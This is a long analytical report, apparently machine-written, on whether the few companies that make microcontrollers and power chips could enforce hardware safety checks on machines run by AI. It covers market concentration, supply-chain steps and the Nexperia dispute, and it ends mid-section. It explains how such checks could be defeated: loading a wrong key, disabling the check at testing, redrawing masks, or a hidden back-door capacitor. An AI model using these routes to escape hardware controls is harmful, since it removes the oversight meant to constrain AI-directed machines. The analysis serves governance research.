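# Concentration among microcontroller makers as a way to enforce safety rules in hardware

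## Microcontrollers, power chips and the argument for control through their makers

A microcontroller (MCU) is a small computer on a single chip, with a processor, memory, and input and output circuits. It controls a device such as a washing machine, a drone or a robot arm. Power chips switch or regulate electric power, and range from single transistors to circuits that manage a whole battery. Most machines with an electronically controlled motor need both. A handful of companies design most of the microcontrollers and many of the power chips that run motors, vehicles and machines. The main ones are Infineon, Renesas, STMicroelectronics, NXP, Microchip and Texas Instruments.

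That concentration suggests a way to enforce safety rules on machines, including those that take orders from AI systems. The companies could build verification circuitry into their chips that blocks an action unless a required signature, limit or proof checks out. Enforcement would then not depend on the owner's honesty or on the software upstream. It is harder to say whether the companies have that much control over the world's machines, which depends on how the chips work, who makes them and who else could make them.

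### One motor and its chips

A cordless power tool is a convenient example of the parts at work. Texas Instruments' *18-V, 600-W BLDC Motor Inverter Reference Design* (2023) is a circuit published as a starting point for engineers. It drives a brushless motor, the kind in many power tools and lawn mowers, from an 18-volt battery. A brushless motor turns only if electronics outside it send current through its windings in the right order, so it can't run from a direct connection to the battery.

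The microcontroller does the computing. It reads the rotor's position from three magnetic sensors, the speed the user wants from a knob, and the current, battery voltage and temperature from other inputs. Its program uses these readings to work out which windings should carry current next, and the chip sends out the result as six on-or-off signals at about 3.3 volts. It is a modest computer, with an 80-megahertz processor, at most 128 kilobytes of program memory and 32 kilobytes of working memory.

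Those six signals are too weak to run the motor. Power transistors switch the motor's current, and Texas Instruments' *TPS28225-Q1* (2011), the data sheet for a different chip, explains that a 3.3-volt signal cannot turn one on properly. A gate driver is a chip that takes the controller's low-power signal and supplies the higher voltage and current the transistor needs, according to Microchip, a rival maker. The gate driver in the power-tool design works at 12 volts and delivers bursts of up to 1 amp to switch a transistor on and 2 amps to switch it off. Six power transistors then pass as much as 33 amps continuously through the motor, switching at 20,000 cycles a second.

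The microcontroller controls when the current switches, the gate driver amplifies the microcontroller's signal, and the power transistor switches the current. Texas Instruments makes all three kinds of chip and could in principle build a check into any of them.

The choice of chip matters because the chips handle different information. The microcontroller's program contains everything about the motor's task, such as its speed, its direction and when it should stop. Circuitry in the microcontroller could check who signed the program, or whether a command stays within a limit. The gate driver receives only the six signals and a few voltages, currents and temperatures, which can't be used to tell a drill from a weapon. However, a lock in the gate driver would work whichever microcontroller a builder connected to it.

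Motor circuits already block some commands in hardware. The transistors work in pairs, and if both in a pair conduct at once, they short-circuit the supply. Microchip's *Power Stage*, a guide to motor drives, describes fixed logic that prevents this by putting a short delay between the two commands. The gate driver in the power tool also shuts down if it overheats. These checks compare a few electrical quantities with fixed limits and keep the circuit from damaging itself. Checking whether a drone has permission to fly is a much larger task, though the last step, holding the transistors off, would be the same.

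### Makers, fabs and foundries

A chip maker is a company that designs chips and sells them under its own name, even if another company manufactures them. A fab is a factory that makes chips, and a foundry is a fab that makes them for other companies. The largest foundry company, TSMC of Taiwan, has never sold a chip under its own name, and in its 2024 annual report it again promises customers that it won't. Texas Instruments is a chip maker with its own fabs. Many chip makers manufacture some of their chips themselves and order the rest from a foundry.

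Fabs differ in how fine a pattern they can make. A process node is a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, labelled in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip. Nodes of 28 nanometres or larger count as mature, and most microcontrollers are made on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) puts mature-node chips at 88% of all chips sold in 2023 but only 40% of sales by value, because they are cheap.

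A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few suppliers that controlling them controls what passes through it. The fab is a chokepoint for advanced chips, and the US government uses it as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Fabs already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer fell under export controls. The rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Three days after the rule took effect, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that it had reportedly led TSMC to stop shipping to Chinese designers while they showed that their 16- and 14-nanometre chips did not break the rule.

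Control of this kind is weak for microcontrollers and power chips, because too many fabs can make them. About 60% of the world's chip-making capacity is at mature nodes. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025), China had 33% of that mature capacity in 2023, with the rest spread over the United States, Japan, Europe and other places. Tracing a chip back to its fab is also difficult. For the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, officials surveyed 97 companies that put chips in their products, and 44% could not tell whether any of those chips came from a Chinese foundry. Sellers seldom pass the information on, and the chip itself often bears no visible sign of where it came from. The same officials asked 22 chip suppliers about the chips they order from Chinese foundries.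 For 41% of those chips the supplier was already using another foundry as well, so closing one door would not have stopped production. (For another 31% the suppliers knew of no other foundry that could do the work, so the freedom to move has limits.)

Car chips are a partial exception. In 2021 OCAC News reported an estimate by a Taiwanese research institute that TSMC made about 70% of the world's contract-manufactured car microcontrollers. An order to TSMC alone would have hurt carmakers badly. But the figure excludes microcontrollers that chip makers produce in their own fabs, and it covers only cars.

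### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, give the fullest statement of the idea of putting safety checks into the hardware of machines in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They worry that a sufficiently capable AI system could outwit any human guard, but note that it still could not prove a false theorem. They also point out that proofs can be extremely hard to find yet easy to check, and cite a general proof checker of only 300 lines of code. An AI system that nobody trusts could therefore write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker and the rule that the proof is about.

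The paper's central term is *provable contract*, meaning secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action takes place. The hardware might check a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved a program or command, or a mathematical proof, which shows something about what the program will do. The paper calls hardware governed by such a contract *provably compliant hardware*. Its examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of processor that runs most AI systems) that will not run unproven code. *Proof-carrying code*, an idea the paper traces to the computer scientist George Necula's work in the late 1990s, is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys a stated rule.

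Suppose the rule for a power saw were that the blade must not turn while the guard is open. An engineer would first have to write the rule in a formal language, defining "open" by a sensor reading. Whoever wrote the motor program, human or AI, would attach a proof that the program can never break the rule. The saw's hardware would check the proof when the program was loaded and leave the transistors off if the proof failed. The hardware could be simpler if it checked only that an approved body had signed the program, but the blade's safety would then depend on that body's judgement.

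The two authors want this to be universal and call for a global industry standard for compliant hardware. They compare the policy to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell, but in their version enforcement would be automatic. The law would oblige "all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware" to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof of compliance. They would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. GPUs come next, along with the factories that make them and their supply chains, but the list does not include microcontroller makers.

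The paper repeatedly mentions drones and robots, however. Tegmark and Omohundro include military drones among the "sensitive" devices that a network of provable contracts must protect, and they want formal methods to cover hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". The phrase "sufficiently powerful" may not cover all of these devices. If it refers to computing power, a GPU qualifies and an 80-megahertz microcontroller plainly does not, although a chip of that class can control a drone's rotors. If it refers to a machine's ability to affect its surroundings, the mandate applies to nearly every company that sells a motor controller. The paper sets no threshold that would settle the matter, but the case for working through microcontroller makers depends on the second reading.

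Omohundro's later writing leaves the question open too. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) sketch a hopeful future in which chip makers use AI to design provably secure chips "for every function" and governments sign treaties that hardware enforces. That would include microcontrollers, but they do not discuss the companies that sell them or why those companies would go along. In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro gives the job of enforcement to the makers of drones and robots, who could block control by any AI system that lacks a reliable record of its origin. He also warns that a device in an adversary's hands is much harder to secure than one in a data centre with guards and fences. This matters a good deal here because almost every motor controller is in its owner's hands.

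The closest engineering proposals are for AI chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each of which would independently check for an up-to-date authorisation to run. The same principle would apply to a motor controller, but the design might be uneconomical there because it assumes a large, expensive chip.

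### The argument in five premises

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument for enforcing safety rules through the companies that make microcontrollers and power chips. It combines the mechanism from the 2023 proposal with a choice of companies based on the structure of the chip market, and it rests on five premises.

1. A few companies supply most of the chips.
2. Those companies decide what is on a chip, whichever fab makes it.
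3. Useful verification circuitry fits on the chips at a bearable cost.
4. Governments or customers can bring the companies to add it everywhere.
5. Buyers who do not want it cannot easily go elsewhere.

If all five hold, the chip companies are a chokepoint even though the fabs are not. They are far from equally secure.

Market data can test the claim that a few companies supply most of the chips. The relevant figure is each company's share of the chips used in the machines the rule is meant for. Its share of total sales is only a rough guide, because a company may dominate in cars and sell very little to builders of small drones.

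There is some good evidence that the companies control the design wherever the chips are made. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, American or European companies had designed virtually all the chips from Chinese-owned fabs in the respondents' products. A circuit added by those companies would have been in the chips from China too. However, a dishonest fab can alter a design. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that uses an extra capacitor hidden on a chip, which a rare instruction charges until it opens a back door. A more ordinary limit is that the customer writes the chip's program, and the circuit is of little use if the customer can leave it switched off.

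The premise about cost contains two conflicting demands. A signature check is fairly simple, but it shows only that somebody approved the program. A proof would show more, but it requires a formal rule for each type of machine and enough memory for a checker alongside a program that may have only 128 kilobytes available.

Persuading the companies may not be enough to put verification circuitry everywhere. Coverage, the share of equipment in use whose chips carry the circuitry, would rise slowly even if every company agreed tomorrow, because the new chips would go only into new machines and existing machines would keep running for years. It would also stall if the companies fitted the circuitry to their expensive chips and left it off the cheapest.

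The premise about buyers is separate from the one about market share. Today's shares come from a market in which buyers do not have to choose between chips with such a lock and chips without one. Adding the lock to some chips would give buyers a new reason to choose between them, and past sales cannot measure its effect. Chinese makers such as GigaDevice are the obvious alternative, particularly where their chips are pin-compatible with established ones, meaning that they can replace them without a redesign of the circuit board. The pressure to switch would also vary among buyers. A washing-machine manufacturer might never notice a check that its software always passes, but someone building a machine that the rule forbids would notice at once and might need only a few hundred chips from another supplier.

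## How concentrated the chip makers are

Six companies received about 89% of worldwide spending on microcontrollers in 2024. But revenue is an awkward measure for a safety rule, which has to work on every machine. A company can put its chips into hundreds of millions of machines a year and still earn too little to stand out in a ranking by sales. Power chips also come from a wider group of companies than microcontrollers do.

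### World revenue in 2024

GigaDevice, a chip maker in Beijing, applied in 2025 to list its shares in Hong Kong. Its application includes *Industry Overview*, a chapter of market research by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that ranks the eight largest sellers of microcontrollers. The chapter replaces the names of GigaDevice's rivals with letters, but gives headquarters and founding dates that identify them.

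| Company | Headquarters | Microcontroller revenue, 2024 (US$ million) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Germany | 3,991.8 | 20.2 | 408.0 |
| Renesas | Japan | 3,467.1 | 17.5 | 306.3 |
| STMicroelectronics | Switzerland | 3,337.7 | 16.9 | 285.6 |
| NXP | Netherlands | 3,102.4 | 15.7 | 246.5 |
| Microchip | United States | 2,150.3 | 10.9 | 118.8 |
| Texas Instruments | United States | 1,461.8 | 7.4 | 54.8 |
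| Nuvoton | Taiwan | 289.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GigaDevice | China | 230.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The six largest microcontroller makers have 88.6% of the market. Texas Instruments, the sixth largest, sold about five times as much as Nuvoton, the seventh.

The last column is used to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a company with 20% of a market adds four times as much to it as one with 10%. The eight squares add up to about 1,424. The remaining companies hold 8.8% between them, and none has a larger share than GigaDevice's 1.2%, so their squares can add at most 8.8 × 1.2, or about 11. The index therefore lies between 1,424 and 1,435, about the same as for a market split equally among seven companies.

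US competition authorities use this index to judge mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The authorities still use those guidelines, according to Chambers' legal handbook *Merger Control 2026* (2026). The microcontroller market is clearly below that threshold. Under the 1982 guidelines, a market that scored between 1,000 and 1,800 was "moderately concentrated".

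The threshold is meant to identify markets in which a merger would weaken competition. But someone who wants a circuit in every chip needs to know how many companies must agree and how much of the market would remain outside if they did. A simple count of the large companies is more useful for this than the index. The US Department of Justice also allows such a count, and considers it most useful where there is a gap between the significant competitors and their smaller rivals. The drop after Texas Instruments is such a gap. Agreements with four companies would cover 70.3% of world revenue, and agreements with two more would raise that to 88.6%.

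These companies answer to several governments. The three European ones have 52.8% of the market, the two American ones 18.3% and Renesas, which is Japanese, 17.5%. No single country, including the United States, could impose a rule on most of the market by regulating only its own companies.

### How mergers reduced the number of companies

Renesas combines the chip divisions of the Japanese companies Hitachi, NEC and Mitsubishi, according to heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders*. NXP bought Freescale, a former division of Motorola, in 2015. Microchip bought Atmel in 2016, and Infineon bought Cypress in 2020. These mergers reduced nine businesses to four, which together with STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments make up today's six.

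By a rough calculation, the mergers added at most about 590 points to the index. If Renesas were split into three equal parts, and Infineon, NXP and Microchip into two equal parts each, with their combined shares unchanged, the index would fall from 1,424 to about 833. The businesses that merged were not equal in size, so undoing the mergers would lower the index by less.

Mergers between the largest companies would now meet legal resistance. US authorities presume a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 points to the index and leaves it above 1,800, although the companies can try to rebut the presumption. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares. Combining STMicroelectronics and NXP, the two smallest of the top four, would add 2 × 16.9 × 15.7, or 531 points, and raise the index to about 1,955. Microchip and Texas Instruments could combine and stay below 1,800, at about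 1,585. Mergers might therefore leave a regulator with five companies to deal with, but probably not two or three.

The mergers reduced the number of chip makers more than the variety of chips. Infineon still sells the PSOC family, which it acquired with Cypress, alongside its AURIX chips for cars, according to its announcement in Silicon Saxony's *Infineon extends its leading position in the global microcontroller market* (2026). heise online lists eight kinds of processor core used in microcontrollers besides Arm's, and notes that the larger makers each produce many variants. A company that agreed to enforce safety rules in hardware might therefore have to redesign several families of chips.

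### Why the estimates differ

Other research firms rank the same companies at the top. According to heise online, Omdia estimates that Infineon had 23.2% of a $22.1 billion market in 2025 and that the five largest companies together had around 80%. The five are the same as in GigaDevice's filing, but NXP ranks second and Renesas third. Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle* puts the combined share of Infineon, NXP, Renesas and STMicroelectronics at almost 70% in 2024, which agrees with Frost & Sullivan's 70.3%.

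Shares and rankings also change from year to year. Infineon (2025), citing Omdia, reported that its share rose from 17.8% in 2023 to 21.3% in 2024, when it took first place for the first time.

The firms disagree more about the size of the market. Frost & Sullivan's figure for 2024 is $19.7 billion. Omdia's is about $22.2 billion, calculated from its 2025 total and the 0.3% fall it reports for that year, and IoT Analytics' *IoT MCU market* gives $23.2 billion. The figures differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a microcontroller. Yole Group includes the secure chips in bank cards and similar products, a category it expects to reach about $7 billion by 2030. SemiMedia reports that WSTS, the industry's statistics body, cut its forecast for the 2024 market to $23.2 billion, or $8.8 billion without car and security chips. The smaller figure includes chips for power tools, washing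 machines, factory equipment and drones.

Research firms disagree even about which use of microcontrollers is the largest. China Micro Semicon, a Chinese maker of very cheap microcontrollers, applied for a Hong Kong listing in 2026. The *Industry Overview* in its application, also by Frost & Sullivan, puts consumer electronics first, with 38.3 billion yuan of world revenue in 2024, compared with 35.2 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion) for cars. Yole Group puts cars first. It forecasts $13 billion of revenue from car microcontrollers in 2030, with growth of 3% a year, which implies nearly $11 billion in 2024, more than twice Frost & Sullivan's figure. The firms agree fairly well on who sells microcontrollers but disagree widely about what the chips go into, which is the information a safety rule would need.

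In the same filing, Frost & Sullivan group "edge AI, robots, drones, etc." as emerging industries (edge AI is AI that runs on the device itself). This group bought 6.2 billion yuan of microcontrollers in 2024, about 4% of the world total. It was the fastest-growing group, at 11.6% a year since 2020, but it is too small to have much effect on the companies' shares of the whole market.

### Revenue and the number of chips

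China Micro Semicon sold 1.94 billion microcontrollers in China in 2024. According to its *Industry Overview*, that was 12.6% of all microcontrollers sold there, which put the company third, behind Infineon with 14.5% and Renesas with 14.1%. By revenue it came eighth, with 1.2%. Its chips cost 0.37 yuan on average, or about five US cents, while many global suppliers averaged around 60 cents. The company says its prices are lower because its customers, who mostly make consumer electronics and smart home devices, watch costs closely and need little computing performance.

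A rule that covered every company with more than 2% of Chinese revenue would therefore miss one chip in eight from this company alone.

The effect is visible worldwide too. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast that the average price of a microcontroller would fall by five cents to $1.01 in 2025, which implies about $1.06 in 2024. Dividing Omdia's figure for 2024 revenue by that price gives about 21 billion chips, though this total could easily be wrong by several billion because the price and the revenue come from different firms. On this estimate, China Micro Semicon's sales in China would be about 9% of the world's microcontrollers and about half of 1% of world revenue. Definitions are also a problem. I-Connect007's *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015) reported that the research firm IC Insights expected makers to ship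 25.4 billion microcontrollers that year at an average of 65 cents, but that count included chips for smartcards.

There appears to be no public count of the world's microcontrollers by company, but revenue and prices can be used to estimate how much smaller the six companies' share might be by units. A group's share of units equals its share of revenue times the market's average price, divided by the group's own average price. Companies outside the six have 11.4% of revenue. If their chips cost half the market average, they make about 23% of all microcontrollers. At a quarter of the average, they make about 46%, and the six make little more than half. China Micro Semicon's own price is about a twentieth of the average. The other companies outside the six must charge much more on average, because at that price the group's revenue would correspond to more chips than the world buys.

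The Chinese data contain a counterexample, since Infineon, Renesas, NXP and STMicroelectronics together had nearly the same share of revenue in China (45.9%) as of units (47.0%). But the unit figures for these four look doubtful. They imply that Infineon's chips sold for an average of 3.4 yuan in China, while those of all companies outside the four, excluding China Micro Semicon, averaged about 4.8 yuan. Many of those companies are small and compete on price, so their chips should not cost more than Infineon's. China Micro Semicon's figures for its own sales are more reliable, because it knows how many chips it sold and what customers paid.

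Chip counts are also biased, because many of the cheapest chips go into products that no safety rule would cover, and a chip in an electric toothbrush counts as much as one in an industrial robot. Neither filing gives shares for the machines a rule would target. Revenue probably overstates the six companies' share of the chips in those machines if builders use cheap chips, as they might in small drones, and understates it if the machines need expensive, certified parts, as cars do.

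### China's share of demand

China bought 56.8 billion yuan of microcontrollers in 2024, about 40% of the world total of 140.3 billion yuan, according to China Micro Semicon's filing. The established companies have a smaller share there than worldwide. Renesas had 13.7% of Chinese revenue, Infineon 13.5%, NXP 10.3%, Microchip 8.7% and STMicroelectronics 8.4%, for a total of 54.6%. Texas Instruments ranked below them, so it had at most 8.4%, and the six together had between 55% and 63%, compared with 88.6% worldwide.

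These percentages are more reliable than the amounts of money printed beside them, some of which do not add up. But the percentages conflict with GigaDevice's filing, although the same consultancy supplied both. If the five largest companies had 81.2% of world revenue, as in the filing, they earned 113.9 billion yuan. About 31.0 billion of that came from China, which leaves 82.9 billion from other countries. The whole market outside China was worth only 83.5 billion, which leaves 0.6 billion for all other companies combined, yet Texas Instruments alone must have earned more than 5 billion there.

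At least one of the figures must be wrong. Frost & Sullivan drew on WSTS for the world total and on the China Semiconductor Industry Association for the Chinese one, and the two may count different products or companies. Omdia and Yole Group both support the high world share, which suggests that the filing overstates the size of the Chinese market or understates the foreign companies' share of it. Alternatively, the world total may leave out many small Chinese makers, in which case the six have less than 88.6% of the world market. China Micro Semicon's filing gives the world's top five only "around 70%", which would remove the contradiction.

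The established companies' position is weakest in Chinese consumer electronics. Renesas leads with 9.8% of revenue, followed by Microchip with 7.9%, STMicroelectronics with 4.7%, Infineon with 2.8% and China Micro Semicon with 2.1%. NXP and Texas Instruments are not in the top five, so neither can have more than 2.1%. The six established companies together have less than 30% of this market, and its HHI is below 350. They do better in smart household products, where Renesas, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Texas Instruments together have 43.0% and China Micro Semicon is third with 6.9%.

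China is also an important market for the established companies. Infineon's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) attributes 29% of the company's revenue across all products to mainland China and Hong Kong. Adding a circuit that Chinese buyers rejected would put a large part of Infineon's sales at risk.

### Cars

Car microcontrollers are the strongest case for the premise. Infineon alone had 32.0% of this market in 2024 (Silicon Semiconductor, *Infineon bolsters global lead in automotive semiconductors*) and 36.0% in 2025 (Auto Innovations, *Infineon strengthens automotive semiconductor leadership*, 2026). The 36.0% share adds 1,296 points to the HHI. Two rivals with 16% each would push the index above 1,800, the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, so this market very probably qualifies.

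This applies to a car's microcontrollers, not to its chips in general. In TechInsights' *Market Model*, the five largest suppliers had only 47% of all car chip sales in 2024. Infineon had 13%, NXP 10%, STMicroelectronics 9%, Texas Instruments 8% and Renesas 7%.

The companies' strong position in car chips also inflates their share of the whole market. Yole Group describes car chips as a small market by number of chips but the largest by revenue, because each chip is expensive. A rule for vehicles could rely on a handful of companies, but the 88.6% figure is much weaker support for a rule that covers cheaper machines, since car chips make up a good part of it.

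### Power chips

The market for power chips is larger and less concentrated. Infineon (2025), again citing Omdia, puts its own share of power discretes and modules at 17.4% in 2024. Discretes are single components such as transistors, and modules combine several of them in one package. Infineon is the market leader, so no company has more than 17.4%, and the HHI cannot exceed 17.4 × 100, or 1,740. The true HHI must be far lower, because reaching that limit would require nearly every company to be as large as Infineon.

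Several of the leading companies are outside the six. Yole Group's *Power electronics in flux* values the world market for power devices at $26.2 billion in 2024 and ranks Infineon, STMicroelectronics and the American company onsemi as the top three. Four Chinese companies, CRMicro, Silan, BYD and CRRC, entered the top 20 that year. The rank of BYD, best known as a carmaker, depends heavily on how the market is defined. It was 19th in Yole's ranking but seventh in Omdia's ranking of discretes and modules for 2023, according to All About Industries' *Breakthrough for Chinese manufacturers in the global power semiconductor market*.

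Even in cars, where the established companies are strongest, the list of power-chip suppliers is different. Infineon led STMicroelectronics by nine percentage points of market share in 2024, and STMicroelectronics had about twice the revenue of Texas Instruments, according to TechInsights' *Automotive Power Semiconductor Market Share* (2025). onsemi and Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, came next. By 2025 Bosch had risen to third place in a market worth about $13.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *2025 Automotive Power Semiconductor Vendor Share* (2026).

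GigaDevice's filing values the market for power-management circuits at $48.1 billion in 2024, more than twice the market for microcontrollers. Totals for "power semiconductors" vary with how many of these circuits they include. TechInsights' *Power Semiconductor Market Share 2Q24* puts the total at $11.8 billion for one quarter of 2024, a rate of about $47 billion a year. Infineon had $2.2 billion of that quarter's total, or roughly 19%.

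A lock in the power stage would therefore need more companies to agree than a lock in the microcontroller would. Bosch, onsemi and BYD would all have to take part. BYD makes power chips for its own cars, so it could do without chips from the established companies.

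## Control at the chip company compared with control at the factory

A chip company decides what is on its chips, whichever factory makes them, so the premise about control of the design mostly holds. But the company also needs plants to make, test and package the chips, and many of these belong to other firms or are in other countries. A dispute over the Dutch chip maker Nexperia, which began in autumn 2025, showed that a company's legal control can have little effect when a plant abroad stops following instructions.

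### From design to distribution

Suppose a company designs a microcontroller with a circuit that checks the signature on a motor program and keeps the motor off if the check fails. The chip goes through seven steps before a device builder can use it.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | Who could add or leave out the check | Who could find it missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers turn a list of functions into a layout, the exact shapes of every layer | Chip company | Chip company, or the supplier of a licensed block | An auditor with the design files |
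| Masks | A mask maker copies each layer's pattern onto a plate | Chip company supplies the layout, foundry accepts or refuses it | Mask maker, by altering some connections | Chip company, at testing |
| Wafer production | A fab prints the layers onto a disc of silicon | Fab decides whether to produce and how much | Nobody without new masks | Chip company, at testing |
| Testing | A machine runs a test program on every chip | Chip company writes the test, a plant runs it | Chip company, by switching the check off | Whoever runs the test |
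| Key loading | Someone writes into the chip the key that decides whose signatures count | Chip company or its customer | Whoever loads the key, by loading the wrong one | Anyone who tries a correctly signed program |
| Packaging | A plant cuts up the wafer and encases the chips | Packaging plant decides whether to deliver | Packaging plant, by substituting another chip | Chip company or buyer, by testing samples |
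| Distribution | Distributors sell the chips to device builders | Chip company and distributor | Distributor, by mixing in counterfeits | Device builder, if the chip can prove its origin |

Most chips go through testing before packaging and again afterward. Chip companies can load keys at either test or leave that step to the customer.

The chip company decides nearly all of a chip's functions during design, but it seldom designs everything itself. The processor core often comes from Arm, a British company that licenses its designs to chip makers. Arm could put a check into many companies' chips at once, but only into chips that use its cores.

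A foundry receives the layout and runs software to confirm that the shapes are wide enough and far enough apart to print. This doesn't reveal what the circuits do. A dishonest foundry could run extra wafers and sell the chips itself, but they would come from the same masks and contain the same safety check. To remove the check, someone would have to find it among millions of shapes, redraw the connections around it and pay for new masks, which a skilled team could do given time and money.

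The chip company itself could drop the check far more easily. Chip makers often sell the same chip design as several products by switching off some functions during testing. Under pressure from a large customer or a government, a company could offer a version with the check disabled without designing anything new.

Key loading is probably the weakest step. The body that approves programs signs them with a secret private key. The chip stores the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. On many microcontrollers today, the device builder loads its own public key so that its products run only its own software. For a safety rule, the chip company would have to load the approving body's key instead and make it permanent. If a plant loaded a different key, the chips would have a working check that accepted the wrong programs. Testing a chip with a correctly signed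 program would expose the swap, unless the plant had added its own key alongside the right one.

A chip can also hold its own private key and use it to answer a random challenge, which proves that the chip company made the chip. Device builders could use this test to spot counterfeits. But anyone who copied the keys at the plant could make counterfeits that pass the test, so the company would want to load the keys only where it trusts the staff.

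### Refusing and adding

A fab can refuse to make a chip but doesn't choose what the chip does. The chip company makes that choice, and it can add functions only to its own designs.

A government can block a chip without the designer's consent by getting a foundry to refuse to make it, as the US government does with advanced chips. This also works quickly, since a foundry can stop production within days. It fails when the designer finds another fab, which is often possible for mature chips.

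A function that the chip company adds stays on the chip when the company changes foundries. Introducing it takes much longer than introducing a control at the factory, because the company needs a new design, new masks and new tests, and the effort is wasted if buyers switch to a different chip company. Texas Instruments owns fabs, so it has both kinds of control, but only over its own chips.

A government could try to combine the two kinds of control by having foundries accept only designs that contain a certified circuit. The requirement would then apply even to chip companies that would never add the circuit voluntarily.

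In the simplest version, the circuit would have a fixed layout, and the foundry would look for it in every file. Foundries already insert ready-made blocks into customers' layouts, so they could probably recognise one. But finding the block would not show that it did anything. A designer could leave it unconnected, or give the processor a second path to the motor outputs. To rule out both, somebody would have to trace every path between the processor and those outputs, using design files that chip companies guard closely.

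A certification body could do the tracing instead. It would examine the full design in confidence and sign a digital fingerprint of the final layout. The foundry would then only need to compare the fingerprint and verify the signature, which takes seconds. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal divides the work this way.

The combined scheme is most promising for car microcontrollers, because TSMC dominates their contract production. It would work less well for other chips. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts about half of the world's mature and commodity chip capacity in China. Even if the Semiconductor Industry Association's lower figure is right, foundries outside China could not cut off supply by acting together, and any foundry that took part would risk losing orders to those that did not. The scheme would also miss chips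 that companies make in their own fabs, unless the government applied the same rule to those fabs.

### Where the six companies make their chips

All six companies own fabs. Texas Instruments makes most of its chips itself, while Renesas and Microchip combine their own production with orders to foundries. According to heise online, the large European makers also make some of their microcontrollers themselves and order the rest from TSMC, GlobalFoundries of the United States and UMC of Taiwan. Infineon and NXP are also partners in ESMC, a fab under construction in Dresden. TSMC owns 70% of it and will run it, while Infineon, NXP and Bosch hold 10% each, so the chip companies will be more like customers than owners.

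Infineon and STMicroelectronics also have their own fabs and packaging plants in Asia. Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry, makes microcontrollers that STMicroelectronics sells in China.

An arrangement like this gives the foundry the layout, the masks and a working manufacturing process, but it need not include the original design description or any private keys. If the two companies fell out, Hua Hong would be technically able to keep making the same chip, with whatever check STMicroelectronics had designed into it. Removing the check would require the redrawing and new masks described above. But if a local plant also loaded the keys, it could defeat the check by loading a different key.

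The Chinese government would gain more direct powers. It could forbid exports from the plant, or allow it to make only chips that have the check switched off or use a key the government chooses. STMicroelectronics could refuse, but would then lose the local production.

A partner may also learn enough to compete. The Dutch news site IO+ reports suspicion inside Nexperia about WingSkySemi, a Chinese partner fab that began selling similar power transistors under its own brand. A former employee told the newspaper NRC that nobody could prove a leak.

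### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, but no microcontrollers. It grew out of Philips's semiconductor division, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion parts a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $2.04 billion, so the average part sells for about two cents.

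Nexperia had split production between Europe and Asia. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* lists wafer fabs in Hamburg and Manchester, and packaging and testing plants in China (Dongguan and Wuxi), Malaysia and the Philippines. About 70% of shipments came from Dongguan, according to the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit. Many parts therefore began in Europe, went to China for finishing and returned to European customers, according to the German broadcaster DW.

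#### Nine days in autumn 2025

Three governments and a court acted within nine days. On September 29, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Wingtech, Nexperia's owner, had been on the list since December 2024, so the rule affected Nexperia, as Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) acknowledged.

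The next day the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law unused since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's supply of chips. The company also needed permission to move parts of the business or dismiss executives. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister acted because the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, had improperly transferred assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

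On October 4, the Chinese commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain parts made in China. Three days later the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the Dutch government says it was not involved.

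Accounts differ on what provoked the export ban. The Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, calls the Dutch intervention the root cause of the trouble, while the American legal publication Lawfare considers the ban a likely response to the change in US export controls. The intervention and the US change both came in the week before the ban, so we can't tell from the timing which one provoked it.

#### Legal control and the Dongguan plant

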